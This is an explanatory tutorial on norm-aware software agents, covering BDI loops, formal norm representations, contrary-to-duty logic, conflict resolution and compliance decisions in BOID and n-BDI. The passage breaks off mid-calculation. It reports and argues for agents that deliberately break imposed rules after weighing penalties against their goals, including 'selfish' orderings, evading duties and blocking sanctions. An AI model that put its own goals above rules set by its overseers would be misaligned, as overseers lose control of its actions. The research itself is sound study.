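# Norm-aware autonomous agents: how to build software agents that weigh rules against their goals

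## What a norm-aware agent is

A norm-aware agent is a computer program that considers rules, and the consequences of breaking them, when it chooses what to do. It stores the rules as information it can consult, and it can decide to break one. The field that builds such programs, normative multi-agent systems, dates from the 1990s. A multi-agent system is a set of programs that act in a shared setting, such as bidders in an electronic auction or robots in a warehouse, and it is normative when explicit rules regulate what they do. A review of the field by Criado, Argente and Botti (2011) links the need for such rules to open systems, where the participants differ from one another and come and go. Norms are a way to coordinate these participants, each of which acts autonomously.

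### Agents and the BDI cycle

An agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals without step-by-step instructions. Hollander and Wu found in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (2011) that most designs for norm-following agents build on the beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) model of how an agent works. Computer scientists took this model from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described practical reasoning as weighing conflicting considerations in light of what one believes, wants and cares about.

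Despite their psychological names, the beliefs, desires and intentions of a BDI agent are parts of a program. Beliefs are its information about the world, other agents and itself, and may be stored in an ordinary database. Desires, which programmers usually call goals, are the states it is meant to bring about. Intentions are the plans it has committed to. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explained the need for intentions using an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. The wind can shift while the program is still working out a landing sequence, or while an aircraft is flying to meet its slot. The program must sometimes reconsider, or it would carry out plans that no longer made sense, but if it reconsidered everything at each step it would spend its time calculating. Storing the current choice as an intention lets the program keep to it until something important changes.

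A BDI agent runs in a loop whose basic steps have changed little in thirty years, according to *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, illustrates the loop with an agent that has to get to work.

The agent begins by collecting new readings from its surroundings and any new goals. It then updates its beliefs, for example that the office is far away and that it has no car. Next it chooses a goal, getting to work, and looks in its plan library, a collection of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. The library has four plans for this goal: walk, use a ride-sharing service, drive, or take public transport. Walking requires a short distance and driving requires a car, so only ride-sharing and public transport remain. The agent selects public transport, which becomes an intention, and carries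 out one step of it, going to the station. Then the loop starts again, and in later passes the agent boards the train, waits until it arrives and gets off. A step can also be a goal itself, in which case the agent finds a plan for it and stacks that plan on top of the current one.

Nothing in this loop represents a duty to buy a ticket. Rao and Georgeff argued that such a program needs beliefs, desires and intentions, but they did not claim that these were enough. Researchers in sociology and distributed artificial intelligence were already questioning whether they were. Norm-aware agents add a representation of what the agent ought to do.

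### Norms and sanctions

A norm is an explicit rule that states what an agent must, must not or may do under given conditions. The agent can break the rule unless the system prevents it. In Winikoff and colleagues' example, a commuter on public transport has an obligation to hold a valid ticket or else pay a fine. A rule against making phone calls on the train would be a prohibition, and a rule that children under five may travel without a ticket would be a permission. Permissions get less attention because they do not constrain the agent, and Winikoff and colleagues leave them out of their programming method for that reason.

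The fine is a sanction, a consequence attached to breaking a norm. Exclusion from the service or a damaged reputation would also count, and Hollander and Wu also use the word for rewards given to agents that comply. Paying the fine is a duty that the passenger could also break, so the chain of duties ends only at a punishment that somebody can impose by force.

Without the ticket norm, the commuter agent boards the train without paying and does not represent this as wrong. With the norm, it can add buying a ticket to its plan, ride without one after taking the likely fine into account, or decide that the ticket and the fine both make the train a poor choice and drive instead (if it has a car). Winikoff and colleagues require a norm-aware agent to be capable of all three, so a program that can only obey norms does not qualify.

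An authority wrote down the ticket rule, and norm-aware agents are built to handle imposed norms like this one. Conventions can also emerge with no author, as when people who keep meeting in a corridor come to pass on the right. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, observe that researchers usually represent imposed norms explicitly, as statements of duty, and leave emergent ones implicit in what the agents do. Researchers who work on emergence therefore study how a population comes to agree, and mostly use agents with very simple ways of choosing. Ashery and colleagues, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), studied this with large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text. They paired models at random, had each pick a word from a list and rewarded the pair for matching, and they argue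 that shared conventions arose spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, reply that the outcome would look the same if the models had simply absorbed this well-known game from their training text.

### Three ways to make agents follow a rule

A programmer could make the commuter hold a ticket without using norms by writing "buy a ticket" into the public transport plan, just before boarding. The agent would then buy one every time, even when it was exempt. If the operator changed the fare rules, somebody would have to find and rewrite every plan that involved a train.

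*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) is the classic study of rules built in at design time. One of its examples is a Stanford project that aimed to put about 100 mobile robots in one building, with members of the department programming them individually. No one person could plan for every encounter between robots, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might spend most of their time negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead proposed social laws, which are restrictions that the designers agree on before the system runs. Each programmer obeys these laws and can assume the others do too. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

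They worked this out for robots moving on a square grid with n cells to a side. Their simplest traffic law sends every robot around one snaking loop through every cell. No two robots collide, and each reaches any target within a number of steps proportional to n², but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach the cell beside it. A more elaborate law assumes that robots can sense others one cell away. It lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and prescribes how to move inside each block. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a robot can make a trip that would take t time units on an empty grid in about t + 2n, which is about three times as long for a trip of length n.

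People devised both laws. To automate that work, a program must find a law under which every agent can always get from one important state to another, whatever the other agents do. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently, but the problem becomes tractable under certain restrictions.

Another way to secure compliance is to build the rule into the environment, which researchers call regimentation. A station can install gates that open only for a valid ticket, so the agent's program hardly matters. This works because the operator can turn a duty to hold a ticket into a barrier against entering without one. Duties to act are often harder to convert. As Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues point out in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), a system can block a forbidden action, but it can guarantee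 a required one only by forcing the agent to perform it, and an autonomous agent makes its own decisions. A shop that wants its buyers to pay has to rely on incentives, such as withholding the goods until they do. Physical barriers can also fail, since a determined traveller can break through a metro gate.

The remaining option is to leave the platform open, tell the agent the rule and the fine, and send inspectors through the train. The agent then chooses whether to comply, and the system detects violations and responds to them. This is called enforcement. Norm-aware agents are designed for this setting.

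### The case for letting agents break rules

The field's main argument for building agents that can violate norms is that norms are, in Winikoff and colleagues' phrase, "flexible constraints". Agents usually obey them, which makes behaviour predictable and interaction simpler. But a rule's author cannot foresee every situation, and sometimes obedience does more harm than a breach. They give the example of the COVID-19 lockdowns, when some people went out despite a complete ban because they felt they needed to see their families. Hollander and Wu add that violations can benefit the system as a whole by steering it towards a better rule than the one it started with.

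Andrighetto and colleagues also take a technical argument from earlier work on the logic of norms. A specification that rules out illegal behaviour cannot define what should happen when that behaviour occurs anyway. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, for example, a forbidden action leads to an empty set of outcomes, so the model cannot describe a robot that drives on the left or how the other robots should respond to it.

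A system that permits violations gives weaker guarantees. Shoham and Tennenholtz could prove that their robots never collide. A designer who lets robots weigh the traffic law against their own goals can promise only that a collision breaks the rules and carries a penalty. Even the penalty is uncertain, because detection and punishment can fail. Andrighetto and colleagues note that violations may go unnoticed too often, and that an agent may block the sanction or get the rules changed.

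This objection is strongest where one organisation writes all the code. The collision theorem holds "provided that all programmers abide by the law", and Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory had taken obedience for granted. When each agent has a different designer, some designers may find it irrational to follow a law. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) still counted compliance among the most important and most ignored issues in the area. They noted that a breach can be accidental, since one failed message can cause it. The built-in rule looks like the better choice for a fleet of robots under a single owner, where a breach means a crash. In an open system, the designer can guarantee compliance only for actions that the system itself can block.

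### A short history

With social laws, designers fixed the rules before the agents ran. In the late 1990s, researchers began to study how agents themselves could reason about norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) traces this work through "deliberative normative agents", which are aware of the norms around them and can choose to violate one in a particular context. The paper then covers the later Normative Agent Architecture, which labels forbidden actions but keeps them among the agent's options.

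Other researchers worked on the agent's surroundings. Pablo Noriega's 1997 thesis began the Fishmarket approach, whose standard example is the fish auction at Blanes on the Costa Brava. During the 2000s, this and similar approaches grew into platforms for electronic institutions, software that structures and polices dealings between agents as an auction house does for buyers and sellers. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, defines an institution as a set of rules, external to the agents, that separates correct from incorrect action, sets sanctions and keeps a record.

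In the 2010s, researchers built norms into agent programming languages. N-2APL and N-Jason extended existing BDI languages so that an agent short of time could decide which goals to drop or which norms to break. In the ν-BDI framework, agents chose which norms to violate by comparing utilities. All three required changes to the underlying platform, but a more recent method by Winikoff and colleagues does not.

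Developers no longer program every agent plan by plan. Reinforcement-learning agents learn their behaviour by trial and error from a numerical reward, and agents built on language models can take their rules as ordinary prose. Work on deliberate violation also continues. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reason about whether to obey, under a governance system that sorts their violations by type. The system sanctions some violations but also records them as signs that the norm may need reform. It also sanctions trolls, but gives them no influence over reform.

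## Writing norms in a form an agent can use

A person can follow the rule "passengers must have a valid ticket" as written, but a program has to compute whether the rule applies to it, what would satisfy the rule and by when, and what happens if it doesn't comply. Researchers therefore split each norm into parts that software can test separately.

### The parts of a norm

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, write a conditional obligation as a tuple, an ordered list of items:

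⟨c, O(i, o), d, s⟩

If condition c holds in the current state of the environment, agent i must bring about a state in which o is true before deadline d. If the agent fails, the system applies the sanction s, which is a change to the environment. Their example is an academic conference whose organisers assign submitted papers to reviewers. With the abbreviations spelled out, the norm for reviewer r and paper p is:

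⟨collecting and assigned(p, r), O(r, reviewed(p)), notification, blacklisted(r)⟩

Once the conference is collecting reviews and the organisers have assigned paper p to reviewer r, the reviewer must return a review before the organisers start notifying authors. A reviewer who misses that deadline goes on a blacklist.

Every item must be something software can check or do. The conference system can check its current phase and whether a review has arrived, and it can add a name to a list. It could not enforce a duty to write a fair review until somebody defined a test of fairness.

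A prohibition has the same layout, with F (for "forbidden") in place of O. An agent incurs the sanction every time it breaches a prohibition, but only once if it misses an obligation. For example, if a conference bans papers longer than eight pages and rejects them without review, an author who submits three such papers receives three rejections.

Winikoff and colleagues write their ticket rule in a format called ADICO, which the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced. The letters stand for the format's parts, with the I taken from "aim".

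| Part | Ticket rule | Nearest item in the tuple |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | a passenger of public transport | agent i |
| Deontic | must | O |
| Aim | have a valid ticket | o |
| Condition | when riding public transport | c |
| Or else | pay a fine | s |

The rule applies to an agent only when the attributes and the condition both hold. ADICO has no separate place for a deadline. The ticket rule does not need one, because the duty lasts as long as the ride, but the reviewing rule's deadline would have to go in one of the other parts. The "or else" part also differs from s, because the passenger has to pay the fine, whereas the conference system carries out the blacklisting.

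An aim can be an action, such as buying a ticket, or a condition, such as having one. BDI agents have trouble with prohibitions on conditions. To obey a rule against being on the train without a ticket, an agent would have to predict whether a course of action leads to that situation before choosing it, and BDI platforms do not support this. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the condition instead, in this case boarding without a ticket. They acknowledge that the two rules are not equivalent, although the substitute often works. For example, a rule against boarding without a ticket does not cover a passenger whose ticket expires during the journey.

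Some formats define norms entirely in terms of actions. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. One of its norms is ⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩. The f marks a prohibition. The agent must not build a shelter for 3 time units after detecting a shock, and the penalty for a breach is 5. Another norm obliges the agent to stop distributing water for 2 time units after it detects poison, with a penalty of 10 if it does not. Because the penalties are numbers, the agent can subtract them from the value of reaching a goal.

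This notation still leaves the designer to decide whether the norm forbids starting to build a shelter within the 3 time units or only starting and finishing one within them. Building a shelter takes 4 time units in the scenario, so nobody could ever break the second version.

Researchers have not agreed on a single list of the parts of a norm. In their 2017 survey *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues compared more than thirty papers and found three elements in every norm: a type (obligation, prohibition or permission), a behaviour, and whoever the norm applies to. A norm may apply to a named agent, an organisation or a role such as "reviewer". Roles suit open systems, where the designer does not know in advance which agents will join. Formats differ in whether they include start and end conditions, sanctions, rewards and the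 setting in which the norm holds.

### The life of a norm

The reviewing norm is a template until somebody assigns a paper. Suppose the organisers assign paper 12 to a reviewer called Ana during the collection phase. The condition is now true of Ana and paper 12, and a particular duty arises:

obligation(Ana, reviewed(12), notification, blacklisted(Ana))

This is a detached norm, and one template can produce hundreds of them, one for each pairing of paper and reviewer. In the design by Alechina and colleagues, the software that runs the conference checks the condition and sends the detached norm to the agent as a message, so the agent does not have to watch for the condition. They also assume that the agent can translate the deadline into clock time, such as 5 pm on Friday, because it cannot plan around an event with no date.

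If Ana returns the review before notification begins, she has fulfilled the duty and it ends. If notification begins first, she has violated the duty, and the system adds her name to the blacklist.

A duty can also expire because the reason for it has gone. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues give the example of a flood in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*. Rescuers must not evacuate people into an unsafe area, and this prohibition ends when the area becomes safe. They must send emergency services from a nearby area to any area at high risk, and this obligation ends when the risk falls. The reviewing tuple has no item for such an ending, so if the author withdraws paper 12, nothing in the tuple releases Ana from reviewing it. The designer would have to add an end condition or change the duty to "reviewed or withdrawn".

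A system that acts on violations also needs to record which norm the agent broke. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) presents a logic program for tax rules in which each violation can include the tax year and the rule's identifier.

### Reaching a state and keeping it

Researchers who check business processes against regulations would call Ana's duty an achievement obligation, because she has to make something true once. They use the term maintenance obligation for a duty to keep something true over a period, such as a passenger's duty to have a valid ticket for the whole ride.

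*Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) defines achievement and maintenance obligations over a trace, the sequence of states that a process passes through. Each obligation is in force for some stretch of the trace. An achievement obligation is satisfied if at least one state in that stretch meets its requirement, and a maintenance obligation is satisfied if every state does. An achievement obligation has a trigger, a requirement and a deadline. For every state i in which the trigger is true, the requirement must be true in some state j, at i or later, and the deadline must not have fallen in any state before j.

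When a monitor can confirm compliance or a violation therefore depends on the duty. It can record Ana's duty as fulfilled as soon as the review arrives, but it cannot record a violation until the deadline has passed. For the ticket, it can record a violation as soon as the passenger is without one, but it cannot confirm compliance until the ride ends. An inspector who sees a valid ticket at one stop still does not know whether the passenger had it at the previous stop.

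*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) points out that maintenance obligations are often used to implement prohibitions. For example, a ban on phone calls during the ride is a duty to keep "making a call" false until the ride ends.

For each achievement obligation, the designer must also decide whether it is preemptive and whether it is perdurant. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) has separate symbols for these properties. An obligation is preemptive if an agent can meet it before it comes into force, as when a passenger buys a ticket the day before travelling. It is perdurant if it remains in force after being violated. The reviewing tuple does not specify whether Ana's duty is perdurant, and so whether she still has to review paper 12 after the organisers have blacklisted her.

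### Counts-as rules and legal positions

The norms above mention reviews, bids, tickets and payments, but an agent receives files, signals and bank messages. A counts-as rule connects the two by giving a plain fact an institutional meaning. In an auction, for example, raising a hand counts as making a bid. Researchers also call such rules constitutive norms, and they call obligations, prohibitions and permissions regulative norms.

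In eFLINT, a programming language for norms, a programmer can write a counts-as rule as an ordinary if-then rule. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) gives the example "if X is a car, then X is a vehicle". This lets the programmer keep an interpretation in one place. If a regulator decides that electric scooters are vehicles too, the programmer can add one rule to make every norm about vehicles apply to them.

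The language takes its other basic concepts from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, who described legal positions as pairs that link two parties. A duty held by one party is paired with a claim held by the other, so if a buyer has a duty to pay, the seller has a claim to the payment. A power is the ability to change somebody's legal position by an act, and the person whose position can change has the matching liability, which here does not imply fault. For example, signing a purchase agreement exercises a power because it creates an obligation to pay.

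An eFLINT program makes these pairs explicit. It describes each act by listing the actor, the recipient and the facts or duties that the act creates or ends, and each duty by listing the holder and the claimant.

Programmers have connected eFLINT to BDI agents through components called normative advisors. An advisor runs alongside an agent and keeps the record of duties and powers, so the agent's own program does not have to contain the rules. In a simple marketplace, a seller offers an item at a price, and the offer gives the buyer the power to accept. When the buyer accepts, its advisor records a duty to pay, which the buyer owes the seller, and a duty to deliver, which the seller owes the buyer. The advisor reports both to the buyer agent, which adopts payment as a goal and stores delivery as something to expect. When the agent observes the delivery, it informs the advisor, which removes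 the seller's duty.

Recording the buyer's claim to the goods, as well as the seller's duty to deliver them, lets a programmer have the buyer send a reminder or complain to a market authority if the goods do not arrive. A statement of the seller's duty alone would not record who is entitled to the delivery.

An actor may also have the power to do something without having permission to do it, as van Binsbergen and colleagues note. Suppose a bishop forbids a priest to marry a certain couple and the priest holds the wedding anyway. The priest has broken a rule, but the couple may well be married. If they are, a program that treated the prohibition as a lack of power would wrongly record them as single, and would then make mistakes about the rights and duties that depend on their marriage.

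Van Binsbergen and colleagues base their assessment of eFLINT on 11 software systems that use it. Most are laboratory or test systems, and one is a working service that an industrial partner maintains. The language is meant for software experts. Lawyers are supposed to use FLINT, a simpler companion notation that presents each act as a form with fields for the actor, the object and the result. With either notation, somebody must still interpret the source text and decide which legal category the facts of a case fall under. Experts can disagree about both, but the program applies one reading consistently.

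### Permissions as exceptions

The effect of a permission depends on how the system treats actions that no rule mentions. Shams and colleagues let their agent do anything that no norm prohibits, so a permission on its own would add nothing. In a logic that Laurence Cholvy and Frédéric Cuppens published in 1995, by contrast, an action is permitted only if some norm permits or obliges it. The same list of rules can therefore leave an unlisted action permitted in one system and not in another, so a designer has to state the default along with the rules.

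In a permissive system, permissions serve mainly as exceptions to prohibitions. Cholvy and Cuppens illustrated this in 1998 with table manners. A general regulation forbids diners to eat with their fingers, but a special regulation permits it when they are eating asparagus. The permission has an effect only if the special regulation has priority over the general one, so an exception needs a ranking as well as a permission.

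Explicit permissions play a similar role in compliance checkers. In *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health*, a positive permission implies that no contrary obligation or prohibition is in force.

### Duties that arise from a violation

A passenger who travels without a ticket must pay a fine. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when somebody has broken another duty. Norm-aware agents need such obligations, since they may break a rule on purpose and must then determine what they are required to do next. The logic that philosophers first developed for reasoning about duties handles contrary-to-duty obligations badly.

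In standard deontic logic, O(p) means "it ought to be that p". It is true if p holds in every ideal world, a possible world where everything is as it ought to be. If there is at least one ideal world, two principles follow. First, if O(p) and O(p → q) are both true, where → means "if … then", then O(q) is true. Second, O(p) and O(¬p), where ¬ means "not", cannot both be true.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case that these principles cannot accommodate. It consists of four statements, in which g stands for "he goes" and t for "he tells them he is coming":

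- A man ought to go and help his neighbours: O(g).
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O(¬t).
- He does not go: ¬g.

Nothing is wrong with this story in ordinary English. The statements are compatible, and none of them follows from the others. In standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

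1. O(g) and O(g → t) together give O(t), so he ought to tell them he is coming.
2. ¬g and ¬g → O(¬t) together give O(¬t), so he ought not to tell them.
3. O(t) and O(¬t) cannot both be true.

One of the two conditional statements has the O outside the "if" and the other has it inside. Writing both in the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If we write "if he goes, he ought to tell them" as g → O(t), it follows from the fact that he stays at home, because an "if … then" statement in this logic is true whenever its "if" part is false. If we instead write "if he does not go, he ought not to tell them" as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O(g), because he goes in every ideal world and the "if" part is false in all of them. The opposite recommendation, O(¬g → t), follows from O(g) for the same reason.

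The trouble comes from defining duty by ideal worlds. Nobody breaks a duty in an ideal world, so these worlds don't show what to do after a breach.

Practical languages avoid the problem by treating a norm as a rule that produces a duty when a fact becomes true. A programmer could write Chisholm's story as three such rules. The man must go by noon. If he has gone, he must tell his neighbours. If noon has passed and he has not gone, he must not tell them that he is coming. When he stays at home, the system records a violation of the duty to go, and the only new duty is not to tell them that he is coming. The system never derives a duty to tell them from the duty to go, so no contradiction arises.

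Several notations in the survey by Santos and colleagues work this way. One writes the rule about fines as (getFine, O(payFine)), which means that if you get a fine, you must pay it. The contract language CL attaches a reparation clause to an obligation, and the clause takes effect when a party breaks that obligation. The "or else" part of ADICO can do the same.

This solution creates a timing problem. The man should warn his neighbours before he sets out, but a rule that applies only once he has gone creates that duty too late. The designer has to find an earlier trigger, such as his decision to go, or combine the two duties into a single duty to tell them and then go.

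### Conflicts between norms

Two norms conflict when fulfilling one violates the other. The conflict is direct if one norm obliges an agent to do something that the other forbids it to do. A permission and a prohibition also clash, but less severely, because the agent can avoid any violation by not using the permission. A norm can also conflict with the agent's own goals, in which case the agent has to decide whether to comply.

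Indirect conflicts arise between norms about different but related actions. Suppose an agent must board the 8:05 train and must not enter platform 2, and the 8:05 leaves from platform 2. The norms have no term in common, so a program can find the conflict only if it has the train's platform number. Conflict Checker, a Java program by Viviane da Silva and Jean Zahn, uses the designer's description of such relationships. A later version of the method applies a norm about a university to its institutes, then to the professors in each institute, and finally to an individual professor. It can then compare the result with other norms that apply to that professor.

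Vasconcelos, Norman and Kollingbaum (2009) developed a method for detecting conflicts between norms with numerical limits. In their rescue scenario, one norm obliges an agent to place a sensor at a grid position with X between 10 and 50 and Y between 5 and 45. Another forbids placing the sensor where X is between 5 and 60 and Y is between 15 and 40. The method checks whether both norms can refer to the same agent and the same sensor, whether they are active at the same time, and whether any position lies within both sets of limits. The two norms conflict wherever X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 15 and 40.

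Most methods resolve a conflict by deciding which norm has priority, and they borrow three principles from law:

- Rank (*lex superior*) favours the norm from the higher authority.
- Recency (*lex posterior*) favours the newer norm.
- Specificity (*lex specialis*) favours the narrower norm, as with asparagus.

These principles do not always resolve a conflict. In the sensor example, the obligation has the narrower range for X and the prohibition has the narrower range for Y, so neither is more specific. The principles can also give opposite results, as when a new general rule conflicts with an old specific one, and the designer then has to rank the principles. OWL-POLAR, a framework that Santos and colleagues describe, applies recency only when both norms come from the same authority, and specificity only when both belong to the same organisation.

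When two norms conflict, Vasconcelos and colleagues narrow the weaker one just enough to remove the overlap, rather than ignoring it entirely. If the prohibition has priority, the obligation shrinks to two strips of the grid, one with Y from 5 up to 15 and one with Y above 40 and up to 45. The agent can comply with both norms by placing its sensor in either strip. If the obligation has priority, the prohibition keeps only the areas with X below 10 or above 50. When the system removes the norm that caused the narrowing, it restores the other to its original limits.

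Narrowing preserves more of what the rule-makers wanted but requires more computation. According to Santos and colleagues, the time needed to add or remove a norm can grow exponentially in the worst case. The method handles only unconditional norms about actions, so a designer could not apply it directly to the reviewing tuple.

Santos and colleagues concluded that the best method depends on how expressive the norms must be, which relationships matter and whether the check happens before or during operation. Most of the algorithms they could analyse ran in linear or polynomial time, but many papers did not give enough detail for an analysis. Every method for finding indirect conflicts relied on a designer to write down the relevant relationships, and most of these methods worked only within a particular agent architecture.

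They also found that every method for detecting conflicts between norms compared them two at a time. Suppose a passenger must pay by card or by phone, must not pay by card, and must not pay by phone. Any two of these rules are compatible, so a program that checks pairs would report no conflict, although the passenger cannot obey all three.

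## Deciding whether to comply

When a norm conflicts with an agent's goals, the simplest design deletes every goal that would break the norm and lets the agent pursue the rest. Such an agent never decides whether to comply, because the conflicting goals are removed before it chooses what to do.

### Obedience as a decision

In *Deliberate Normative Agents*, Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000) set out a different design, first presented in 1999. They gave agents an explicit notion of a norm and described how norms connect to the rest of an agent's reasoning. Dignum, Morley and colleagues then argued against the filter in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*. They wanted obedience to be a motivated decision, since an agent can have good reasons not to follow a norm that applies to it. For example, a department may expect its staff to attend a weekly seminar, but one of them may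 be obliged to make a phone call at the same time.

Dignum and colleagues distinguish informal standards from rules that carry a fixed punishment. In one workplace, starting at nine is a standard that makes meetings easier to plan. Someone who always arrives at ten gradually loses status but faces no direct penalty. In another, starting at nine is a rule of conduct, and anyone who is late more than three times loses an hour's pay. An agent ranks situations by their benefit to the group when it considers the standard, and by the punishment when it considers the rule.

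They built these considerations into the BDI loop. When a norm's condition becomes true, the program adds an event to the agent's queue, and the agent looks for plans that respond to it. A plan might fulfill the obligation or evade it, as when an unscrupulous agent leaves the country to escape a burdensome one.

Some duties depend on what the agent decides. In their main example, an agent called Al has promised one task to its boss, Bob, and another to a co-worker, Chris, but cannot do both. Al must also warn anyone whose task it does not intend to do. This duty arises only after Al has dropped a task, which is the same timing problem as in Chisholm's story. Suppose Bob's task is trivial, but Al cannot reach him and would look unreliable if it dropped the task without warning. If Al considers the warning only after dropping the task, it must accept the damage to its reputation or reverse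 its decision.

Before the agent chooses, the modified loop therefore adds the duties that each choice would create. Al compares eight combinations of tasks and warnings, including doing nothing and telling nobody. Because duties to a boss outrank duties to a co-worker, it does Bob's task and warns Chris.

The ranking does not resolve every conflict. If Chris is severely stressed and the organisation has a norm against overburdening people in that state, Al may have no objective way to compare this norm with its duty to Bob. Dignum and colleagues leave such cases to the agent's "subjective" preferences, which they regard as part of its personality. A legalistic agent, for instance, ranks punishable rules above informal standards, and a social conformist does the opposite.

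Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, found that neither of two earlier proposals gave a working method. Castelfranchi and colleagues said that agents need a mechanism for deciding whether to comply, but did not specify one. Dignum and colleagues proposed rankings based on social benefit and punishment, but did not explain how to calculate them.

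### BOID and the order of rules

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) turned the ranking into a procedure that a computer can run. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a component containing rules of the form a → w, meaning "if a, then w". An obligation rule might be "if I go to a conference, I must not spend too much".

The agent builds up a set of conclusions, E:

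1. It puts its observations into E. No rule can override them.
2. It finds the rules that apply. A rule a → w applies if a is in E and the opposite of w is not.
3. It applies the rule with the highest priority and adds w to E, along with anything that follows logically.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no rule adds anything new.

Each conclusion blocks any later rule that contradicts it, so the order in which the agent applies its rules matters. The finished set of conclusions, called an extension, contains the agent's goals, and a separate planner works out how to reach them.

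An agent's type is the order in which its components take priority, and the designers write this order as a string of letters. Broersen and colleagues call an agent realistic if its beliefs come first, as they do in six of the 24 possible orders. An unrealistic agent may engage in wishful thinking. For example, if it wants a long vacation and puts that desire ahead of its belief that it cannot get time off, it concludes that it will have both the vacation and no time off.

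Realistic agents are social if obligations come before desires (BIOD, BOID and BODI) and selfish if desires come before obligations (BIDO, BDIO and BDOI). They are stable if intentions come before both (BIOD and BIDO).

Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, illustrate the difference with an agent that intends to go to a conference in Washington. If it goes, it has an obligation to take a cheap room and a desire to stay close to the conference site. It believes that no cheap room is close to the site, and it stores this belief as two rules: a cheap room is not close, and a close room is not cheap. The table shows what happens under two orders.

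| Step | Social order (BIOD) | Selfish order (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Go to Washington | Go to Washington |
| Next rule to apply | Obligation: take a cheap room | Desire: stay close to the site |
| Belief that follows | The room is not close | The room is not cheap |
| Rule that can no longer apply | Desire to stay close | Obligation to take a cheap room |
| Result | A cheap room far from the site | An expensive room near the site |

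A social agent does not always obey, because under BIOD intentions still come before obligations. An agent that already intends to go to the cinema will go, even if it then acquires an obligation to visit its mother. It will visit her only if it reconsiders the intention. Broersen and colleagues accept this because intentions are meant to make behaviour stable.

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, who rebuilt BOID's agent types in another logic, reserved the word "social" for agents that put obligations ahead of intentions. They concluded that such an agent either needs more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks.

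A designer can also leave some priorities tied. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) mentions agents with no general preference between desires and obligations. Ties can produce several extensions, and the agent must then pick one. The 2001 paper lists ways to do this, including a random choice, but acknowledges that all have drawbacks. It reports tests of a prototype on small examples like the Washington trip, which demonstrate the method's logic but not its performance in a large system.

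### What a fixed order leaves out

BOID needs little information from the designer, who supplies the rules and their order but no probabilities or utilities. The designer can also predict from the order how the agent will resolve a conflict.

But an order contains no quantities, so the social agent in Washington takes the cheap room whether the nearby one costs five dollars more or five hundred, and whether the cheap one is ten minutes away or two hours. Dastani and van der Torre suggest refining the order by splitting a component, so that some obligations come before a desire and others after it, but the designer must still foresee which distinctions will matter. Criado and colleagues' main objection to BOID is that the order is part of the agent's program and does not adapt when circumstances change.

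Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) criticise the original BOID on different grounds. They describe an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. BOID gives the right answer if the designer ranks the duty to help above the duty to keep the promise, but the program contains no reason for that ranking. Their revised version, BOID\*, adds rules that start from a purpose: "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break promises, meet the friend". The agent can then compare the value of a life with the value of a kept promise. This makes the reason for the choice explicit, and the same value can be used to settle many conflicts. BOID\* still relies on a ranking, but it ranks values instead of duties.

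### Graded decisions under uncertainty

BOID's rules also treat every condition as either true or false, but a firefighter ordered to abandon a rescue when it becomes too risky can't be certain whether that condition is met. *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments* uses this as the test case for n-BDI, a design by Criado, Argente and colleagues. (n-BDI is a different system from ν-BDI.) An n-BDI agent assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each belief, for its certainty, and to each desire, for its strength.

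The agent first works out how relevant the norm is. Three experts rate its importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to the expert who disagrees with the others and arrives at a combined rating of 0.64. It is 50% sure that the rescue is risky and certain that it is acting as a firefighter, so the relevance is 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.

Next, the agent calculates its willingness to comply by averaging the desirability of the consequences of obeying, weighted by their probability, and subtracting the same average for disobeying. In the example, the firefighter values its own life and a victim's life at 1 each. It has a 50% chance of surviving if it leaves and a 25% chance of saving another victim if it stays. Leaving and staying are also consequences, each with probability 1, but the agent assigns no value to either in itself, so they score 0.

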